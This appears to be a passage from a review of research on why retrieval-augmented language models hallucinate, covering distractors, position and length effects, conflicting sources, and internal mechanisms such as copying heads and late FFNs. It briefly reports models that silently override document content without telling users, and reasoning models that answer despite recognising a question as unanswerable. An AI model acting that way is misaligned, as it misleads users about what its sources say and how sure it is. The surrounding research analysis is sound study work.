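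The available evidence suggests extra reasoning steps often do not help. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that large reasoning models show signs in their traces of recognizing that a question is unanswerable, but then often fail to abstain in the final answer. Their confidence in abstaining was lower in these cases than when they abstained correctly. This pattern resembles the weak correction in smaller models, though nobody has shown that the same heads and FFNs produce it. Training could also be the cause, for example if rewards give no credit for abstaining. A direct test would measure the margin at the end of the trace and check whether the components that Nguyen and colleagues identified still control it.

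## When the retrieved text is distracting, long or contradictory

A model can answer wrongly even when the retriever has found the right passage. The retriever usually returns other passages too, which may resemble the right one, make it harder to find in a long input, or contradict it. Retrieving more passages tends to cause all three problems at once, so the most useful experiments change one property of the input and hold the others fixed. Most of these experiments measure accuracy, and some count a refusal as an error, so a drop in accuracy does not always mean more hallucination.

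### Near misses and random passages

In 2024, Florin Cuconasu and colleagues divided irrelevant passages into random ones and distracting ones, and found that only the distracting ones made answers worse. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, turned this division into a scale. They give a model a question q and one irrelevant passage p, and tell it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not contain an answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

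DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

They call a passage a hard distractor if it scores above 0.8 and a weak one if it scores below 0.2. In the main experiment, they kept the correct passage in the prompt and varied only the passage beside it. They tested the two passages in both orders and averaged the results so that position would not affect the comparison.

| Model | Accuracy with the correct passage only | Points lost with a weak distractor | Points lost with a hard distractor |
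|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 5.4 | 11.5 |

Across all seven models tested, a hard distractor cost 5.9 to 11.5 percentage points and a weak one 0.5 to 5.4.

One of the questions is which movie has the song "On the Road Again". The correct passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*. The weak distractor lists films that used other Willie Nelson songs, and Falcon-3-3B answered correctly with it in the prompt. The hard distractor describes a popular but mistaken belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, and the model gave that film as its answer when the prompt included this passage. Only the hard distractor links a film to the song in question. A closely related passage can do more harm than a random one because it can supply a plausible wrong answer.

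Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated that hard distractor on request, and a passage that states a wrong answer and then denies it is not a typical search result. But ordinary retrieval is also a serious source of distractors. For about half of the questions, no other method produced a more distracting passage than a standard retriever with a reranker. Irrelevant passages were also more distracting the higher they ranked, and reranking made the top-ranked ones even more distracting. A retriever selects passages that resemble the question, and the language model probably relies on similar cues, so an irrelevant passage that ranks high may mislead the model too. Better retrieval may therefore return fewer irrelevant passages, but those that remain may be more convincing.

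Adding distractors usually also makes the prompt longer. To separate the two effects, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, compared prompts of equal length, each containing 20 snippets of 50 words. The small model Phi-2 gave exactly the right answer to 52.5% of questions when it saw only the correct snippet, and to 24.5% when 19 highly ranked distractors were added. Replacing 15 of the 19 with low-ranked snippets raised the figure to 30.5%. Competition from similar text therefore accounts for at least 6 of the 28 lost points. The experiment does not show how much of the other 22 came from the longer prompt and how much from the four highly ranked distractors that remained. The effect also depends on the snippets. With 80-word snippets, the same replacement did not increase the share of exact answers from the study's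 other model, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Newer models lose less accuracy to distracting documents, though some still lose a few points when the documents are on a similar topic to the source. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) asked 270 questions about long documents and added either documents on a similar topic or random ones, chosen without regard to topic. The accuracy of gpt-5-mini was 76.3% with the source alone, 74.8% with four random documents and 70.7% with four similar ones. Grok-4.3 also scored lower with similar documents (68.2%) than with random ones (70.7%), but gemini-3.5-flash scored slightly higher with similar ones. The similar documents were also somewhat longer. The judge marked refusals as wrong, so some of the lost accuracy may come from refusals.

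### Where the passage sits

The best-known finding about long prompts is "lost in the middle", which Nelson Liu and colleagues reported in 2023. They varied where the relevant information appeared in the input and measured accuracy at each position. According to *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026), accuracy was highest when the information came at the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle. This U-shaped curve appeared in GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 1.3 and several open models.

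The design of transformers may explain part of the curve. In most language models, a token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the first passage can influence how the model processes every later one, but the last passage can't influence how it processes the others. *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* cites a proof that this restriction produces a bias toward early text in models with several attention layers.

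Recent models show much smaller differences. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the correct document at five positions among 20 and measured the gap between the best and worst positions. In English, the gap was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. With 500 questions at each position, chance alone could produce a gap of about two points. The problem persists in other languages, and DeepSeek-V4 had a gap of 6.2 points in Arabic. The curve is also not always U-shaped. *Lost at the End* (2026) moved only the correct passage in a system that answers questions about images, and found mainly an advantage for early positions.

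Training data can also create a position bias. *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) considers training examples that list distractors in retrieval order, with the hardest first. Early passages are then often convincing but wrong, so a model does best on this data by discounting early text. Training on examples whose order carried no information flattened the curve in six models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Training can therefore counteract much of the bias, even if the architecture favors early text.

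### Length without distraction

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) found that longer input can lower a model's accuracy in a way that neither position nor distracting content explains. They put the facts of a problem at the start of the prompt, the question at the end and filler in between. In a separate test, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word. With the input extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, as well as it did without filler, but its accuracy on the same problems fell by 24.2%.

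They then removed the distraction in two steps. First, they replaced the filler text with blank space, and performance still fell. In one example, the prompt set x1 = 100 and x2 = x1, and asked for x3 = x2 + 46. After 25,000 spaces, the model wrote that x2 equals 100, but three steps later it wrote that it did not have the value of x2.

In the second step, Du and colleagues blocked all attention to the filler, so the model processed only the facts and the question, as in the short version, but with a large distance between them. At 30,000 blocked tokens, Llama's accuracy dropped from 97% to 47% at adding three listed numbers, and from 62.8% to 41.7% on multiple-choice questions. They link this to an explanation from earlier work, that models see few examples with such large distances during training. They did not test that explanation by training a model differently.

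They also tested a remedy, and the results support the claim that length itself does harm. They had Mistral-7B first copy out the relevant facts, then solve the problem from that copy in a new, short prompt. On school mathematics problems with 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%.

The larger commercial models of the time mostly lost less. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost between 0 and 7 points depending on the task, and Gemini 2.0 improved on school mathematics. (The figures for Claude are hard to interpret because the published table has identical numbers for two tasks.) In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, adding four random documents tripled the typical input to about 360,000 characters but lowered gpt-5-mini's score by only 1.5 points. Length alone therefore seems to be a minor cause of error in recent models when the task is to find and combine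 information in documents. It is less clear whether this is also true of long calculations.

### Repetition among documents that disagree

Retrieved documents often contradict each other. Liu, Ning and colleagues found in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* that Google Search returned conflicting text for as many as 25% of unambiguous questions. *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* reports explicit contradictions among the web paragraphs for 57.2% of 1,814 real questions, each of which had about ten paragraphs. The rates may differ because the researchers chose their questions differently.

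In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) tested whether models reading conflicting documents consider how many independent sources support each claim, as a sensible reader would. The test used GroupQA, a set of 15,058 web documents and 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Naphade recorded each model's answer without documents, then supplied up to ten documents that opposed it. The documents were distinct in one condition and paraphrases of a single document in the other.

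| Model | Changed its answer: distinct documents | Changed its answer: paraphrases | Documents needed: distinct | Documents needed: paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

The last two columns give the average number of documents it took to change an answer, counting only the answers that changed. Changing an answer took fewer distinct documents than paraphrases. For Llama-3.1-70B, distinct documents were also more persuasive than paraphrases when there were only one or two documents. With more documents, paraphrases were more persuasive. Naphade compares this to the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as truer after hearing it repeatedly.

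The comparison may favor repetition, however. The average question has only four or five documents on each side, so many questions probably ran out of distinct opposing documents well before ten. A language model can always write another paraphrase, and its paraphrases may also be clearer than paragraphs scraped from the web. Still, the experiment shows that a single source, reworded several times, can reverse many answers.

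A small calculation shows how copies can outvote a better source. Suppose a user asks whether a museum is open on Mondays. The museum's own page says it is closed, and pages like it are right 90% of the time. Three travel blogs say it is open, and blogs like them are right 70% of the time. If the two answers are equally likely beforehand and each of n blogs counts as a separate witness, the odds that the museum is open are

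(0.7 / 0.3)ⁿ ÷ (0.9 / 0.1)

With n = 3, the odds are 12.7 ÷ 9, or about 1.4 to 1, a probability of 59%. But if all three blogs copied one outdated guidebook, they count as one source, so n = 1 and the probability is only 21%. A model that counts the copies separately will answer that the museum is open, with three documents apparently supporting it. Removing duplicates before the model reads them would help, although reworded copies are harder to detect than identical ones.

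The numbers in the museum example are invented, and the example differs from the main GroupQA experiment because it includes a document supporting the other answer. When Naphade started with one document for each answer, models changed their answers less often and repetition had a smaller effect. In that setup, distinct documents kept more of their influence than paraphrases did for Llama-3.1-70B, but some smaller models still responded more to paraphrases.

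The order of the documents also mattered slightly. When one document supported Llama-3.1-70B's original answer and another contradicted it, the model was 3.5% more likely to keep that answer if the supporting document came first. Naphade also reports that larger models respond less to documents, but the paper's figures for Llama-3.1-70B conflict. It gives an average shift in probability of 0.0074, while the curve it fits to ten models implies about 0.12 at that size.

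### What attention maps can prove

GroupQA shows that documents change answers, but not how this happens inside the model. In *PRISM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism in attention maps, which show how much weight attention heads give to each earlier token. PRISM is mainly a benchmark of 9,448 items that separates errors caused by missing knowledge, wrong knowledge, faulty reasoning and ignored instructions, but the attention maps come from a small additional dataset.

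When a model lacked the relevant knowledge and the context was misleading, its attention concentrated on the wrong tokens and it gave a confident false answer. When the context was correct but contradicted a strong memory, the model's attention was spread thinly and it answered from memory. Wu and colleagues infer that a model without knowledge of its own has no basis for rejecting a misleading passage.

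An attention map shows where a head takes information from, but not what information it takes or whether later layers use it. Information can also travel indirectly, because an earlier layer may already have copied it to another token. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that very different attention patterns could produce identical predictions.

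*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) gives an example from a small transformer trained on number theory. The researchers altered the model's internal state at one input position at a time and measured how much the output changed. The position with the largest effect received less than 1% of the attention in the head they examined, and one of the two positions with the most attention was not among the ten with the largest effects.

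*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) found that attention weights still help to predict how an output will change when part of the input is removed, although they miss interactions between parts. One of Naphade's tests suggests that they are a better guide than asking the model. When asked to name the document whose removal would change its answer most, Llama-3.1-70B was right on only 26% of 200 questions.

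Changing the attention directly provides stronger evidence. In *When RAG Hurts*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied models that use retrieved text to answer questions about images. Relevant text reduced the models' attention to the image by 12.1% to 41.1%, and some correct answers became wrong. A method that restored attention to the image corrected up to 74.68% of the failures. The method also repeated the question in the prompt, so the restored attention may not explain all of the improvement.

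Wu and colleagues' maps fit the idea that misleading text captures the model's attention, but they don't show that this causes the false answer. The study didn't test this directly by blocking attention to the misleading tokens and checking whether the answer changed.

### Training a model to trust its documents

Developers could try to prevent unfaithful answers by training models to follow retrieved documents more closely, but the models would then also repeat the documents' mistakes. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, studied a related kind of training, which teaches models to follow users' instructions. They took questions that a model answered correctly on its own, added a paragraph supporting a wrong answer, and counted how often the model switched to that answer.

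Before instruction tuning, all four open models in the comparison were most easily misled by a paragraph in the assistant's part of the conversation. After tuning, three of the four were most easily misled by one in the user's part, where many RAG systems put retrieved documents. Tuning changed which part misled those three most, but this does not prove that it made models easier to mislead overall. A warning about misinformation helped GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but made no significant difference to the open models.

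Training can also have the opposite effect. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) gave models documents containing false or harmful claims and found that the models often overrode the content without telling the user. Higher-quality models were less faithful to the documents, and experiments with a public training pipeline traced the problem to post-training, the stage that makes a model helpful and safe. Even correcting a false claim can mislead the user. Someone who wants to rebut a misleading leaflet needs an accurate summary of it, but the model's summary would include claims the leaflet never made.

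Amiraz and colleagues found that training with hard distractors made a model better at ignoring bad passages but slightly worse at using good ones. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 800 questions, with either ordinary search results or hard distractors, and tested it on new questions from the same dataset. When the passages lacked the answer, accuracy was 21.0% after ordinary training and 32.0% after training with hard distractors. When the passages contained the answer, the corresponding figures were 62.4% and 59.8%. In half of the hard training examples, the model had to produce an answer that no passage contained. This rewards the model for answering from knowledge stored in its parameters and gives it no practice in abstaining.

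*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) examined training that teaches models to answer when the context is sufficient and abstain when it is not. When the examples of answering and abstaining came from different datasets, models could learn to recognize the dataset instead of checking the context, and some answered almost everything or abstained almost always. Pairing each question with both a sufficient and an insufficient context usually gave better results. But a false passage that plausibly answers the question still counts as sufficient, so even well-paired examples don't teach a model to question it.

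## When the retrieved text is right and the answer departs from it

Models also depart from retrieved text that is accurate, relevant and sufficient. In the museum example, the page gives a closing time of 6 pm and the model writes "5 pm". In *ReDeEP*, Sun and colleagues proposed that late FFNs add too much parametric knowledge to the residual stream, while information that some attention heads took from the document fails to reach the output. Many later studies build on or dispute this explanation. Either claim could be true without the other, and the evidence for each is different.

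### Scores for the document and for memory

To test the account, Sun and colleagues needed to measure how much a model uses each source. Their external context score (ECS) covers the document. For each attention head, the score takes the 10% of context tokens with the most attention weight and compares them with the token being written:

ECS = (e · x) / (‖e‖ ‖x‖)

Here x is the final-layer state for the new token, and e is the average of the final-layer states of the attended context tokens. The formula is a cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If e were (3, 4), a state x of (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, and a state of (4, −3) would score 0. A low score can mean that the head attended to the wrong part of the document, or that it attended to the right part but the information had little effect on the token.

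However, an answer can be similar to the retrieved text and still contradict it. "5" and "6" are both closing times and probably have similar states, so a wrong time could score nearly as high as the right one.

The parametric knowledge score (PKS) covers memory. It uses the logit lens to read the model's prediction just before an FFN (p) and just after it (q), and measures the distance between them with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

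PKS = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q) / 2

KL(p ‖ m) is the sum of p × ln(p / m) over all possible tokens. Suppose only "6" and "5" are possible, and an FFN changes their probabilities from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.6). The midpoint m is (0.6, 0.4), and the KL divergences of the two distributions from m are 0.0915 and 0.0811. The score is their average, about 0.086 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A response's score is the average over its tokens.

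In this example the FFN pushed the model away from the document. But an FFN that changed the probabilities from (0.4, 0.6) to (0.8, 0.2), making the right answer the more likely one, would also score 0.086, because the divergence is symmetric. PKS therefore measures how much an FFN changes the prediction, but not whether the change favors memory. A signed measure, such as the change in the log odds of "6", would distinguish the two cases, since the log odds fall by 1.79 in the first and rise by 1.79 in the second.

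### The evidence from Llama-2-7B

Sun and colleagues computed both scores for Llama-2-7B's truthful and hallucinated responses in RAGTruth, the human-labelled dataset. The average ECS was higher for truthful responses in 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. PKS was higher for hallucinated responses, especially in the later layers. Sun and colleagues used the name "Knowledge FFNs" for the late FFNs whose scores correlated most strongly with hallucination.

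The figure of 1,006 heads is weaker evidence than it seems, because all 1,024 scores for a token use the same state x and differ only in which context tokens are chosen for each head. Anything that shifts x in hallucinated responses will therefore shift most of the scores together.

They also tested whether the heads most closely linked to hallucination were copying heads. A copying head has weights that tend to raise the output score of whatever token it attends to, so researchers can identify it from the weights alone. Across the heads, the copying score correlated at 0.41 with the gap in ECS between truthful and hallucinated responses, and at 0.46 with the strength of the link between ECS and truthfulness. These correlations are moderate, with copying behavior accounting for about a fifth of the variation between heads.

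A low ECS could mean that the model attended to the wrong part of the document, or that it attended to the right part but lost the information. To separate these causes, Sun and colleagues took hallucinated responses, found the part of the document that received the most attention while the model wrote the false words, and asked GPT-4o whether that part was relevant to the error. It was in 77.5% of cases. They conclude that the model usually attends to the right part and then loses the information, perhaps because other heads suppress what was copied. But they did not measure how often attention falls on the right part when the answer is correct. A model writing a wrong closing time would probably attend to the line about opening hours simply because the topic matches.

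Work outside RAG shows that an attention head can attend to the right position and still pass on the wrong content. A head computes keys, which help determine where it attends, and values, which hold the content it passes on. Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, swapped these between pairs of prompts of equal length that called for different answers. When they swapped only the values, models tended to give the other prompt's answer, although the matching of queries to keys was intact. Because the researchers created this mismatch themselves, the experiment does not show whether it happens in ordinary RAG errors.

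Sun and colleagues examined truthful responses to questions that Llama-2-7B could also answer without documents. The parametric knowledge score (PKS) was lower for these than for hallucinated responses. This result makes more sense if PKS measures how much the FFNs change the model's prediction than if it measures how much the model draws on memory, as the name suggests. The FFNs have little left to change when the document and memory agree. A measure of reliance on memory might instead be expected to be high when memory holds the answer.

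To test for causation, Sun and colleagues intervened on the model. They replaced the attention scores of the 32 strongest copying heads with random numbers, which had a larger effect than doing the same to nearby heads in the same layers. In a separate experiment, they multiplied the output of the top five Knowledge FFNs by ten, which had a larger effect than amplifying FFNs in adjacent layers.

They measured the loss on truthful responses, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each token of a known truthful response. If that probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the loss rises by 0.69. A rise shows that the truthful wording became less likely, but not what the model would have written instead. It might have hallucinated, stated the same facts in other words, or produced nonsense, which is a real possibility when an FFN has ten times its normal strength. The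 interventions therefore show that these components matter for producing truthful text, but not that they cause ordinary hallucinations.

### Detection and correction

Sun and colleagues built a detector from the two scores. It adds up PKS over selected FFNs, subtracts ECS over selected heads, and flags the response if the result is high:

H = α × (sum of PKS) − β × (sum of ECS)

On Llama-2-7B's RAGTruth responses, the version that scores individual tokens reached an AUC of 0.73, and a version that scores longer chunks reached 0.75. The best competing method, which has GPT-4o mini check each claim against the document, also reached 0.73. On a second dataset, Dolly, the chunk version reached 0.79 and the best competitor 0.71.

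After *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* split RAGTruth into its three tasks, these results no longer appeared to support the mechanism. The table gives the token version's AUC (0.5 is chance).

| Model | All tasks together | Business descriptions | Question answering | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
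| Llama-2-13B | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The detector is much weaker within a single task, and for Llama-2-7B's business descriptions it is worse than chance. The likely reason is that 86% of those descriptions contain hallucinations, compared with about half of the model's responses in the other tasks. A rule that flags every business description and nothing else scores 0.71 without using the model's internal state. The prompts for this task contain structured data in JSON format, and a simple classifier could recognize them perfectly from that internal state.

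The same problem affects the evidence for the mechanism. Sun and colleagues pooled the three tasks when they compared truthful with hallucinated responses, so some of the difference in ECS and PKS may come from differences between tasks, such as describing a business and summarizing the news. The AUC of 0.64 in question answering suggests that a modest signal remains within a single task.

The detector's settings also fit the account poorly. Sun and colleagues chose the number of heads and FFNs separately for each model and dataset. On RAGTruth, the best token version used 1 head and 10 FFNs for Llama-2-7B, but 3 heads and 30 FFNs for Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-8B has only 32 layers, so 30 FFNs is nearly all of them rather than a late group. Adding PKS to ECS for that model raised the AUC only from 0.734 to 0.752. The settings also did not transfer from RAGTruth to Dolly, where Llama-3-8B's detector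 had an AUC of 0.50, which is chance level.

A correction method called AARF (Add Attention Reduce FFN) comes closer to testing the cause. It computes H for each token as the model writes. When H exceeds a threshold, AARF multiplies the output of the copying heads by a number above 1 (5 on RAGTruth) and the output of the Knowledge FFNs by a number below 1 (0.2 on RAGTruth). If the account is right, the model should then hallucinate less. This prediction is about the answers the model writes instead of the probability of a fixed text.

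GPT-4o compared answers with and without AARF, and Sun and colleagues conclude that the method reduces hallucinations "to a certain extent". The comparison was not blind, because the judge's prompt labelled one answer "AARF" and the other "Baseline". The prompt also always listed the AARF answer first. Even a fair comparison could not separate the effect of the heads from that of the FFNs, because AARF strengthens the heads and weakens the FFNs at the same time.

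### What the scores pick up in other models

*LUMINA* makes a more basic objection, that Sun and colleagues linked their scores to hallucination without showing that the scores reflect the use of documents or memory. To measure document use more directly, it replaces the retrieved documents with random ones and calculates how much the model's next-token predictions change. To measure memory use, it applies the logit lens to find how late in the network the model settles on the word it will output. The paper then tests four predictions about these measures, such as that document use should be higher with documents than without. All four predictions held in four models.

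The tests used more than 65,000 tokens, though, so even a small difference would pass them. One prediction is that business descriptions need more internal knowledge than summaries, and a score that only tracked the type of task would satisfy it. A model may also settle on a word in a late layer because the question is difficult. Combining two facts from a document takes several layers too, and it need not involve memory.

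*InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) recomputed Sun and colleagues' scores in Qwen3-0.6B, a newer and much smaller model, using only questions about company financial reports, which avoids mixing tasks. Truthful responses again had higher ECS, in every head, and hallucinated ones again had higher PKS in the later FFNs. The link with copying heads did not reappear. An automatic detector and language-model judges supplied the labels, and Tan and colleagues dropped the responses on which neither judge agreed with the detector, so the remaining examples may be easier than usual. Still, the late-FFN pattern is evidently not confined to the Llama family or to RAGTruth.

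Tan and colleagues trained a classifier on the two scores, and it reached an F1 of 74.7% on Qwen3-0.6B's own responses. They then ran GPT-4.1 mini's responses through Qwen3-0.6B, computed the scores from Qwen's internal state, and reached 75.4%. Prompting GPT-5 to do the same job gave 76.9%. This result is useful in practice because a tiny model can check a larger one with little compute.

Qwen's FFNs did not help produce GPT-4.1 mini's errors, yet their activity, together with ECS, predicted those errors as well as it predicted Qwen's own. This result is harder to reconcile with a causal reading of the scores. At least some of what the scores measure must therefore be a property of the text, such as how well a sentence matches the document or how probable it is under a model given the document. The ECS that Tan and colleagues used supports this interpretation. It compares the embedding of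 a response sentence with that of the document sentence that received the most attention, and an unsupported sentence will usually match poorly whichever model wrote it.

### The heads that copy from the document

Researchers identify copying heads by their weights, but they can also identify heads by what they do. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) found a small set of "retrieval heads" that copy information from the input to the output, and it attributes both faithfulness and hallucination to whether these heads are active. *DeCoRe* (2024) tested the idea by masking retrieval heads in Llama-3-8B. Masking more of them sharply reduced the factual consistency of the model's news summaries (a correlation of −0.93). Masking random heads produced a more gradual and more variable decline, although the correlation was about the same (−0.94). This suggests that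 retrieval heads matter more than most heads, but that other heads also contribute.

These studies look for heads that retrieve on average. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at which heads retrieve at each step. They hid a short fact in a long text, asked for it, and counted a head as active at a step if the token it attended to most was part of the fact and was also the token the model wrote next. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads were active at a time, but 238 of the 1,024 were active at least once. The sets of heads active from one token to the next had an overlap of only 0.28 (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either).

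Lin and colleagues then masked the active heads at each step and had the model choose the token again. This damaged retrieval far more than masking the same average number of heads from a fixed list of top retrievers. When they masked up to 20 active heads at a time, accuracy fell from 100% to zero, even though several heads from the fixed list became active in their place. Some of this drop is expected, because the experiment disabled the heads that were about to copy the right token, but it still shows that the other heads could not fully take over.

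The pattern also appeared in multi-hop questions, where Lin and colleagues measured the share of a head's attention that went to the supporting facts. Choosing heads step by step had a less consistent practical benefit. In a system that gave the model only the passages its retrieval heads had selected, this method raised the share of exact answers from 39.8% to 45.6% for Llama-3.1-8B but lowered it from 42.8% to 38.4% for Llama-3.2-3B. The other three models gained less than two percentage points.

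If the heads that matter change with every token, a detector or correction that always uses the same few will miss many of them. This may explain why Sun and colleagues had to reselect heads for each dataset, and why Tan and colleagues found no link with a fixed copying score. Similarly, *SPARK* (2026) treats every FFN, rather than a fixed set of Knowledge FFNs, as a possible source of parametric knowledge whose contribution varies with the input and the text generated so far. Lin and colleagues suggest that a factual claim written with no active retrieval head could be a sign of hallucination, but they did not test this.

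### Less memory or more document

Training can make a model more faithful to the retrieved text, and studying the trained model may then show whether it relies more on that text or less on its own memory. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, noticed that among the six models in RAGTruth's question-answering data, those that copied more of their wording from the documents hallucinated less. The models also differed in many other ways, so this pattern could not establish that copying was the reason, and Long and colleagues therefore trained models to copy.

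The researchers prompted a model to answer 365 questions in several styles, some of which reused sentences from the document almost word for word. They then applied direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more probable and the worse one less probable. In each pair, the better answer was one with heavy copying. For questions with a reference answer, they also added the correct conclusion to the best copied answer and wrong conclusions to the other copied answers, so that the training rewarded correct conclusions as well as copying.

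On unaltered documents, the resulting models, called CopyPasteLLM, averaged 95.7% accuracy across three base models and four sets of questions, up from 90.3%. The gains were much larger on documents with deliberately false content, where an answer counts as correct if it repeats the falsehood.

Long and colleagues ran each question with and without its document to see how training had changed the model's internal states, and recorded the leading candidates for each token. They counted candidates that appeared in the document as contextual knowledge, and candidates that the model preferred without the document as parametric knowledge. They plotted the internal states for both groups in two dimensions. The states for contextual knowledge looked almost the same before and after training, but those for parametric knowledge had moved. They infer that training suppressed the model's confidence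 in its memory and left its processing of the document unchanged.

This fits Sun and colleagues' claim about excessive parametric knowledge, but the evidence is indirect. Two-dimensional plots can distort distances, and nobody altered the states to see whether the answers changed. In their other analysis, Long and colleagues found that the trained models gave more weight to words from the document and less to words from memory, so training had changed how the document affected the output, though the plots did not show this.

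One comparison tested ParamMute, which suppresses the feed-forward networks (FFNs) that seem most important for stored knowledge. With Llama-3-8B, ParamMute was 22 to 44 points more accurate than a prompt-based method on three sets of questions with false documents, but only 1.4 points more accurate on a fourth. ParamMute also fine-tunes the model on 32,580 examples, which may account for some of the gain. The results suggest that suppressing FFNs can help a model follow its documents, though the benefit varies across question sets.

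In some systems, an instruction seems to be enough to stop the model from answering from memory. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) told a model to answer only from the supplied context and gave it true passages on unrelated topics. The model abstained in all 147 runs, although it answers 83.7% of the questions correctly without any context. The questions were about well-known people and things, and a passage on another topic is easy to recognize as useless. A relevant document that conflicts with memory on one detail is a harder case. But the result shows that parametric knowledge does not always compete with the context, and that prompts may account for some of the differences between studies.

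A rival account blames attention heads instead of FFNs. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations as Orthogonal Noise*, propose that some heads add components unrelated to the context and so push the model off course. They split each head's output o into a part parallel to the current residual stream and a part o⊥ at right angles to it, and compute

ρ = ‖o⊥‖ / ‖o‖

The method reduces the perpendicular part of any head whose ρ is unusually high for its layer. With this change, Llama-3-70B followed every instruction in 85.8% of prompts, up from 77.5%. The change also improved answers based on supplied documents.

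The benchmark gains do not show that the explanation is correct. The residual stream already contains what earlier FFNs added, so it is a doubtful stand-in for the context. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated vectors are nearly at right angles, so ρ can do little to distinguish useful heads from harmful ones. A head that copies a new fact from the document should also add something new to the stream, which the method could treat as noise. Zhao and colleagues also adjusted the strength of the correction to the task.

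### Strengthening the evidence in real hallucinations

In the most direct test so far, *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (November 2026), Chen, Zhou and colleagues studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They define out-of-context hallucination as a claim that the evidence in the prompt does not support. Because an attention head's output is a sum of contributions from earlier tokens, they could isolate the evidence's contributions and remove, weaken or amplify them while leaving the rest of the prompt in place.

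For a small change, the effect of the evidence on a token's score at one layer is approximately

effect = (size of the change) × (sensitivity of the score) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the change that the evidence makes to the model's state and the direction that raises the token's score. If the angle is wide, a large contribution from the evidence does little, and contributions from different layers can cancel each other. In Qwen2.5-7B, the change grew with depth while the sensitivity shrank, so the product peaked in the middle-to-late layers. The sign of cos θ separates help from harm, which PKS cannot do.

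Chen and colleagues first examined facts that the models had stated correctly. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the supported token minus that of its strongest competitor. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the contribution of the evidence lowered the median margin from 5.1 to −9.3 and changed the chosen token in 87.5% of cases. In the other two models, it changed the token in about half of cases. Removing the contribution of other text from Llama-3.1-8B changed the token in 4.2% of cases. These results confirm that the isolated terms carry the facts, though it is unsurprising that a model needs the evidence to report what it contains.

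They then tested the models on hallucinations that human annotators had marked in RAGTruth. They gave the models each response up to just before the false fact and let them continue. In about 62% of the continuations, the models avoided the original error and gave the supported fact. Removing the contribution of the evidence lowered this figure to between 8% and 14%.

The remaining failures are the most informative because the evidence was present and the model still gave an unsupported token a higher probability than the supported one. The average margin was −5.4, which makes the unsupported token about 220 times as probable. Chen and colleagues added the evidence's contribution at that point, multiplied by a weight β. As a control, they added a random vector of the same size.

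| Weight β | Chose the supported token: evidence | Chose the supported token: random | Stated the supported fact: evidence | Stated the supported fact: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 28.8% | 28.8% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 41.2% | 27.5% |
| 2 | 17.5% | 6.2% | 43.8% | 28.8% |
| 4 | 32.5% | 5.0% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| 16 | 32.5% | 2.5% | 61.2% | 25.0% |

Some continuations stated the right fact even at β = 0 because they reached it after a different first token. Amplifying the evidence fourfold doubled the share of continuations with the right fact, and the random vectors did not help. The percentages imply only about 80 cases, but this is still stronger evidence than a rise in loss on truthful text, because the intervention corrected errors where real hallucinations had occurred.

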